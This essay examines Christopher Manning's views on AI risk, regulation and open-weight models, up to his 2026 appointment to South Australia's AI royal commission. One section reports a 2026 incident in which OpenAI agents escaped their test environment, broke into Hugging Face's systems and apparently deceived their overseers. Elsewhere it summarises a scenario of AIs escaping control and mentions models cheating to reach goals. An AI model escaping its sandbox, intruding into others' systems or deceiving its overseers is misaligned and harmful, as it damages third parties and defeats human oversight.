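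Manning also thought that AI had a long way to go. In the same talk, under the heading "AI in the rest of the 21st Century", he listed breakthroughs it still needed, including better memory of past events, better planning, better models of the world, the ability to learn from less data, and the slow, deliberate reasoning that people do. Progress on reasoning, at least, was much faster than that heading suggests. OpenAI had first reported high scores for o1 on the American mathematics contest in September 2024, shortly before the talk.

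### The question of motive

In spring 2024 Manning ended his Stanford course on language processing with a lecture called *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*. One slide reads, "Should we be afraid of an imminent 'singularity'?" The word usually means a point at which AI improves itself so fast that progress escapes human control or prediction, but Manning defines it more simply, as machines having general intelligence beyond the human level. He then shows a slide from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the industry, about critics who question the logic of extinction arguments and sometimes the motives of the people who make them. The wording is the report's rather than Manning's, but he used nearly the same slide again in late 2024.

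François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, says on the slide that no existing AI model or technique could pose an extinction risk, even if extrapolated far into the future. Joelle Pineau, then a research leader at Meta, objects that "when you put an infinite cost on x-risk" (existential risk), rational discussion of other outcomes becomes impossible. Timnit Gebru, who leads the research institute DAIR, argues that talk of extinction distracts from harms companies are already causing, such as biased systems and the exploitation of workers.

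Pineau's objection is partly right. An expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, so if extinction is an infinite harm, a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs a world war that is certain to happen. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on infinite harm. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a 5 percent chance amounts to 400 million. When the harm is finite, the probability matters again, and the real disagreement between the two sides is about how high it is.

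Gebru's point is about who benefits from talk of extinction, and Bristow and colleagues list several ways it can help technology companies. It makes their products look powerful, which attracts investors and staff. It can lead to burdensome rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and it lets companies appear to welcome regulation while diverting attention from copyright and surveillance. They add that well-meaning academics may serve these interests unintentionally. This is plausible, but the fact that companies stand to gain doesn't show that a given person spoke up for that reason.

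The suspicion is weak for the most prominent signatories. Hinton had just left Google, Bengio was a university professor, and neither was selling AI products. Hassabis ran a company that stood to profit, but a company can also profit when the public is calm about its products, and Manning holds commercial positions of his own. In any case, a person with a bad motive can still be right. Ng took the better course in his letter. He could not see how AI might cause extinction, but he said he would talk to people who could explain the danger, because he respected some of those who believed in it.

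Ng also recommended an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who argues that every new technology sets off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. But these examples include only fears that proved false, so they don't show that all warnings about new technology are wrong.

### What he fears instead

Manning was saying much the same before ChatGPT existed. In *Riding the AI Wave*, a talk at a 2019 engineering symposium, he showed a slide that read "Be afraid of what people with power will use AI to do". He also said that people should fear "the decline of human intelligence" more than the rise of artificial intelligence. He raised the singularity only as a question, then asked whether people would lose their jobs and whether "5–10 enormous technology giants" would get almost all the money. On jobs, he quoted a warning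 from a 1961 *Time* article that automation was destroying unskilled work faster than new industries could replace it. He also showed that word vectors trained on ordinary text link ethnic groups to stereotyped occupations, such as "housekeeper" and "janitor" for Hispanic people.

By May 2023 he was worried more specifically about language models being used for persuasion. On the Stanford podcast he estimated that they could write advertising and political messages for about a hundredth of the usual cost. He thought they could also write them better, because developers can keep tuning a model on what works. He told the host, Russ Altman, that there could even be a separate model for each voter, including one "especially good at persuading Russ Altman". He also worried about disinformation from governments and large companies, and repeated his 2022 concern about bias in models that nearly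 everyone uses.

In the spring 2024 lecture, Manning told students that researchers disagreed about how much AI would worsen misinformation, but that several studies had found people more likely to believe disinformation when AI had written it. One study had found that even propaganda written by GPT-3, a model already four years old, was effective. He closed with a warning, similar to the one from 2019, to worry about what powerful people and organisations will do with AI, and with a long quotation about "awesome technological powers" in the hands of a very few.

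This view is close to that of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), who replied to the extinction statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argue that history shows the greatest risks of technology come from the people who control it.

His late-2024 talk added a risk from the technology itself. Agents, AI systems that carry out sequences of actions such as booking a flight or editing a website, raise the chance of accidents and misuse as people connect them to more systems and let them act more independently. Manning had direct experience with agents because his own group was training them to use websites. He called current AIs "incredibly gullible" and imagined a fast-talking hacker who gets a discount from a customer service agent by claiming secret government clearance. The same gullibility would be far more serious in an agent that manages a power station,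 and it could cause harm without anyone in power intending it.

### What he said about regulation

Manning's statements in 2023 and 2024 do not match the accounts in which he cautions against early regulation. On the podcast, Altman suggested that society would have to decide what AI may do, and asked whether that discussion was happening. Manning said that it was starting, but too slowly and with too little focus on difficult technical issues. He added that there was "just no doubt" that people needed to do more to "regulate what kinds of things are and aren't okay". But he had doubts about the regulators, saying that most of Congress barely understood how current social media worked, let alone language models.

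He still held this view in late 2024. After describing assistants that could simplify people's lives or take away their power, for instance by tracking faces perfectly, he wrote on a slide, "We need regulation and responsible action by companies and individuals". He does not call regulation premature in the interview or the talks.

But people meant very different things by regulation. Less than two weeks after the podcast, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the US Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter *AI #12* that Altman wanted sufficiently capable models to require a licence, which a government could revoke. Mowshowitz thought that draft European rules of the same month would in effect ban open-source models. Manning talks about how people use AI, and asks for rules so that they use it "wisely". Someone can want such rules soon and still think it too early to license the building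 of models. The accounts of Manning's caution may refer to this position, but he does not draw the distinction himself.

### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, argued for delaying regulation in *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, such as $500 million in damage. The governor vetoed it that September. Ball thought the bill was premature because even its supporters mostly agreed that existing models did not pose such threats. If evidence of danger appeared, he argued, legislators could write a better-targeted law, and Congress would probably act instead of a single state.

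Supporters of the bill replied that by then it would be too late. Ball answers that this is true only if three things happen. First, models have to leap from nearly harmless to catastrophic, which he finds believable. Second, the dangerous models have to escape control, because a company releases them openly or fails to police their use, or because a hostile group builds its own. Third, governments have to stand by for the 6 to 18 months this might take. He considers such inaction very unlikely, and points to how quickly the US government took control of much of daily life in the pandemic.

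The argument is a good answer to people who think politicians never react, but its second condition is weak. Ball discusses customers who misuse a company's model and trusts the company to detect them, but he does not consider that someone might steal or leak the model itself. Meta's first Llama had leaked the year before, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. His pandemic example is evidence both for and against his argument. Governments acted within weeks, but the virus had already spread, and millions of people died. A fast response is enough only if the first disaster is small or reversible, which people who fear extinction do not expect.

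Ball and Manning could agree on much. Ball accepts that the law has gaps on deepfakes, and filling them would mean regulating how AI is used. He also says that radically more capable models might require a new policy.

### Open models and computing power

Manning is associate director and a senior fellow of Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to its page about him, but the institute's policy papers do not necessarily represent his opinions. He did not co-write the one most relevant here, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). Its ten authors argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning how much danger an open model adds to what closed models and search engines already make possible, and that the evidence of such added risk is limited. They also warn that licensing, or liability for what users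 do with a model, would burden open developers most. Manning's own position up to 2024 is clearer in *Self-Destructing Models*, the 2022 paper in which he and his colleagues hoped to make open release safer so that regulators would have an alternative to restricting it.

He also had a practical interest in open models, because universities can no longer build the largest models themselves. In slides from 2019, he estimated that training BERT took roughly 320 to 560 days on a single graphics processor (GPU), so a university group with 64 GPUs could have done it in five to nine days. In slides from late 2024, he put the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at 1.1 million days on an H100, a much faster GPU. Meta used 16,000 H100s for about two months, while a university group with 64 would have needed 47 years.

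Academics can therefore study the inside of a model that large only if a company publishes its weights, as Google did with BERT. In *Large Language Models in 2025*, Manning told a workshop that the United States was more likely to keep its lead by supporting universities and open software than by trying to "lock up" frontier AI within a few companies.

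## His 2025 safety talk and his 2026 appointment to a government inquiry

On 23 April 2025, Manning gave a talk at the Large Model Safety Workshop 2025 in Singapore, in which he sorted AI risks into groups and explained how seriously he took each. Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) lists the talk's title as "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". Manning's online list, *A few talks by Christopher Manning*, has no slides or recording of it. The details here come from notes an attendee put online, so the wording, and perhaps some of the emphasis, is the note-taker's.

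### The narrow path

Manning's example of cavalier building was a speech by JD Vance, the American vice president, at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February. Vance was enthusiastic about AI and promised that the US government would not hinder innovation. Manning's example of paralyzing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors had published about three weeks before the talk. In it, AI systems come to outperform people at everything and humanity may lose control of them by the end of 2027. The AIs then quickly build a robot economy before releasing a bioweapon to wipe people out.

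According to the notes, Manning thought both extremes were crazy and wanted a path between them. But the two are not really opposites, because Vance was announcing a policy while Kokotajlo and his colleagues were making a forecast. They also wrote an ending in which the leading company slows down and people keep control. Whether AI could escape human control is a question of fact, and the answer need not lie halfway between Vance's optimism and the worst scenario in circulation.

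Manning divided AI risks into those that developers can reduce with direct safety measures, those that could destabilize society, and "science fiction" or existential risks.

Manning doubted that developers could ever make models refuse harmful requests with complete reliability, and he wanted society to control the harm downstream. This fits his earlier calls for rules about how people use AI.

He also worried that people believe a model's confident answers even when it has made them up. Training on human preferences can make this worse. He cited research by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who found that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them over answers that are true. He offered his own group's factuality training as a partial remedy for made-up answers, and mentioned the group's self-destructing models as a way to make misuse harder.

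### Cheaper AI, lost jobs and unrest

Manning thought that AI researchers should be very concerned about social instability and that they discussed it less than any other risk. He had asked about lost jobs and concentrated wealth in 2019, and in Singapore he explained how both might come about.

He began by saying that models had improved enormously on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and that the cost of running them had dropped steeply. People buy more of something when its price falls, so employers will use more AI, and some of it will replace workers. The economy may create other jobs, but people need time to move into them, and unemployment could stay high in the meantime.

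AI also raises the return on capital, because its owners can use it to automate other inputs to production, including labour. Here Manning relied on the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argues in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that wealth becomes concentrated among the rich when the rate of return on capital is higher than the growth rate of the economy. Manning expected the resulting inequality to cause social dislocation in the short term, with populist uprisings and violence.

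Manning's argument requires AI to raise the return on capital, r, by more than it raises economic growth, g, which is plausible but not certain. If the owners of capital earn 5 percent a year and reinvest all of it while the economy grows by 2 percent, their wealth doubles relative to the size of the economy in about 24 years. If AI raises their return to 7 percent and growth stays at 2 percent, the doubling takes about 14 and a half years. But if AI also raises growth to 4 percent, it takes about 24 years again.

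Cheaper AI may not lead to job losses either. If AI lets one call centre worker do the work of two, and the lower price doubles the number of calls companies want answered, nobody loses a job. Governments can also tax capital, as Piketty recommends, before inequality leads to violence.

An audience member asked why AI was taking over people's jobs instead of their chores. Manning replied that AI could replace specialised jobs but was still poor at general physical tasks, so he expected it to disrupt work more than it helped around the house.

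### No singularity this decade or next

Manning gave existential risk much less weight. He said that predictions like *AI 2027* repeat familiar science fiction themes. He thought they exaggerated, and pointed out that the race to build humanoid robots had not worked out. The resemblance to fiction is a weak argument, since novelists wrote about flights to the moon long before anyone went there. The point about robots is better, because the scenario needs machines that can build things without people.

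He also thought that people misjudge language models in both directions. He thought Yann LeCun, his opponent in the 2018 debate, underrated them, while Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta overrated them by treating high benchmark scores as real-world effects. Manning himself was amazed by what language models trained on enormous amounts of data could do.

His example was programming. He thought the claim that AI will replace most programmers was partly valid. Amazon had used its coding assistant, Amazon Q, to update old software. Junior developers worked about 26 percent faster with AI, but senior developers gained very little.

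He then forecast that there would be no singularity by the end of 2039, and that there might never be one. If one did come, he expected it to happen gradually over decades.

Whether change stays gradual depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research, the mechanism that drives the *AI 2027* scenario. Manning could still be right if experiments and computing power hold back progress, because AI could then take over most of the research without speeding it up much.

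In mid-2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said within a few days of each other that the singularity had already begun, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2*. Both sell AI, and they seem to use the word "singularity" loosely.

Even if Manning is right about the singularity, AI could cause extinction without one. A gradual loss of control over several decades would be just as final as a sudden one, and a system that is far from superhuman in most respects might still help someone make a biological weapon. If his forecast is correct, people would mainly have more time to prepare.

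### When agents break out of tests

In late 2024 Manning had warned that agents would make accidents more likely. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. Three of Manning's Stanford colleagues discussed the incident in September on a panel that did not include him, which Stanford HAI described in *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said that researchers had already seen single models cheat to reach a goal, but it was new to her that hundreds of agents had worked together over a long period. The agents appeared to know that people might notice them, and they took steps to deceive those people. Rob Reich, a political scientist, was more worried by the apparent deception than by the coordination. He thought there was "genuine cause for concern", partly because there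 is no mature science of how such models behave.

The incident supports his warning about accidents but is harder to reconcile with his preference for controlling harm downstream. No customer had asked the agents to attack anyone, and they did so during testing, before there was a product whose use a government could regulate. Rules about use would have come too late, so somebody also has to control what happens inside the company.

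The failure does not show that people are losing control of AI for good. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model, as Mowshowitz notes. Manning had argued in 2024 that AI can be safe without perfect control, and a failure that people notice and stop is consistent with that view. But this outcome is not very reassuring about more capable agents, which might conceal their actions better.

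### The letter on open-weight models

In the summer of 2026 the debate over early regulation turned to open-weight models. Chinese companies had released two very capable ones, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, and the US government was considering closer scrutiny of Chinese open models. It had already used an export-control order to make Anthropic, the developer of Claude, take two closed models offline temporarily. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies responded with an open letter warning against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX later signed it.

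James Landay, a director of Manning's institute at Stanford, agreed with the instinct behind the letter but thought it did not go far enough. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he says that people who download a model's weights can't see what its developers trained it on or why it behaves as it does. He calls this "open distribution," not "an open model." He wants developers to release their code and either the training data or a full account of it, so that outsiders can check and reproduce the work. He also wants universities to build leading models themselves, because a few closed companies would otherwise decide who gets access and whose values the models reflect.

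Mowshowitz thinks the letter is self-serving and wrong about safety. He argues that weights mostly lack the advantage that can make open software safer, which is that many people read the code and fix its faults, because weights are numbers that nobody can read that way. He also points to a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers. The bill exempts open-weight models, as it would have to, because nobody can switch off copies that other people are running.

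That is a strong objection to treating open and closed models alike. Landay's best reply is that closed models can fail or leak too, in ways outsiders cannot detect. His argument is about trust and research more than emergencies, and it does not solve the problem of how to recall a dangerous model.

Manning does not appear to have commented publicly on the letter. The phrase "premature restrictions" resembles the caution about early regulation that some accounts attribute to him, but neither the companies' wording nor Landay's views can be attributed to Manning. His position is hard to guess because his research gives him a reason to want open models, but he took their misuse seriously in his 2022 paper. He also does not seem to have revisited his Singapore forecast in public during 2026.

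### South Australia's royal commission

On 10 August 2026 Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced what his government called Australia's first royal commission into AI. He had just returned from meeting OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple in the United States. According to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026), he called AI an exciting opportunity but said that, unchecked, it was "a material risk to the way our society operates" and to the future of work. He expected AI "gone bad" to "make social media look like a walk in the park", and he did not want children to leave school able to use ChatGPT but unable to read, write and do arithmetic.

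A royal commission can compel witnesses to appear and hand over documents, and can fine or imprison those who refuse, as Law Handbook SA's *What is a royal commission?* explains. It cannot make laws. The government wanted this one to propose policies instead of investigating past events, according to the South Australian Government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*.

The government appointed Manning on 1 October, together with Iain Ross, who chairs the commission, and Kate Pounder. Ross is an economist and former Federal Court judge who was once a senior union official and later ran the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, and has worked with OpenAI. *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (South Australia's Department of the Premier and Cabinet,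 2026) describes Manning as "the lead AI researcher at Stanford University", which overstates his position, since he is one of many professors there.

The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) sets out the terms of reference. The commissioners are to examine how AI could raise productivity and make local industry more competitive, and how the state can gain AI's social benefits while protecting people from its risks. They will look at schools, workplaces and jobs, including ways to soften the effects on employment. They will also identify laws and policies that encourage safe and responsible development and use of AI. They must consider whether innovation remains "human-centric" and how AI affects public trust and the democratic process. Their recommendations should account for the need for practical action in the short to medium term.

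Those subjects are close to what Manning calls social instability. The reported terms do not mention extinction or AI escaping human control, although the commissioners could raise them under the wording about safe development. The government set these priorities, so they are not evidence of Manning's own.

The inquiry will not cover data centres and other AI infrastructure, although the government's original outline included them and their demands on water and electricity. Malinauskas said that how society uses AI was "far more consequential than where a data centre gets built", as quoted in Information Age's *South Australia announces AI royal commission*. He may be right, but some residents had been upset about where data centres would be built. Firmus Technologies, an AI infrastructure company, bought land in two South Australian towns in May, and a petition to keep data centres out of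 the state circulated in June.

The government expects the commission to cost up to A$3 million, and the final report is due by 1 July 2027. Ashton Hurn, the state's opposition leader, called the commission "a $3 million headline". She said a parliamentary committee had already studied the same issues and made 15 recommendations, and that the government should first report how many it had carried out. Malinauskas replied that the money was "chicken feed" next to what AI could cost society. Hurn's complaint about duplication is reasonable, but the inquiry can still add to the committee's work, since AI is changing quickly and a royal commission can compel evidence.

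Governments can also use an inquiry as an excuse to put off regulation, but South Australia's has said it will not delay any state AI rules or policies because of the commission, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026).

Manning has a financial stake in the industry he will help to examine. He is a general partner at AIX Ventures, which invests venture capital in AI start-ups, and a distinguished member of the technical staff at Moonlake AI, a start-up. Information Age lists both posts without criticism, and nobody seems to have raised a conflict of interest in public, so there has been no official response. One is still needed, because the commission will advise on how widely and quickly the state should adopt AI, Pounder has worked with OpenAI, and the state signed an agreement with OpenAI in the same summer that it set up the inquiry. People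 who know the technology well often have commercial ties to it, and Ross's background in labour relations provides some balance, but publishing a statement of each commissioner's interests would help more.

The appointment is not evidence that Manning has changed his mind. He was already asking for regulation in 2023 and 2024, and he can advise a government on jobs and schools while still thinking extinction is a remote danger. The final report may not show whether his views have changed, because three commissioners will write it together.
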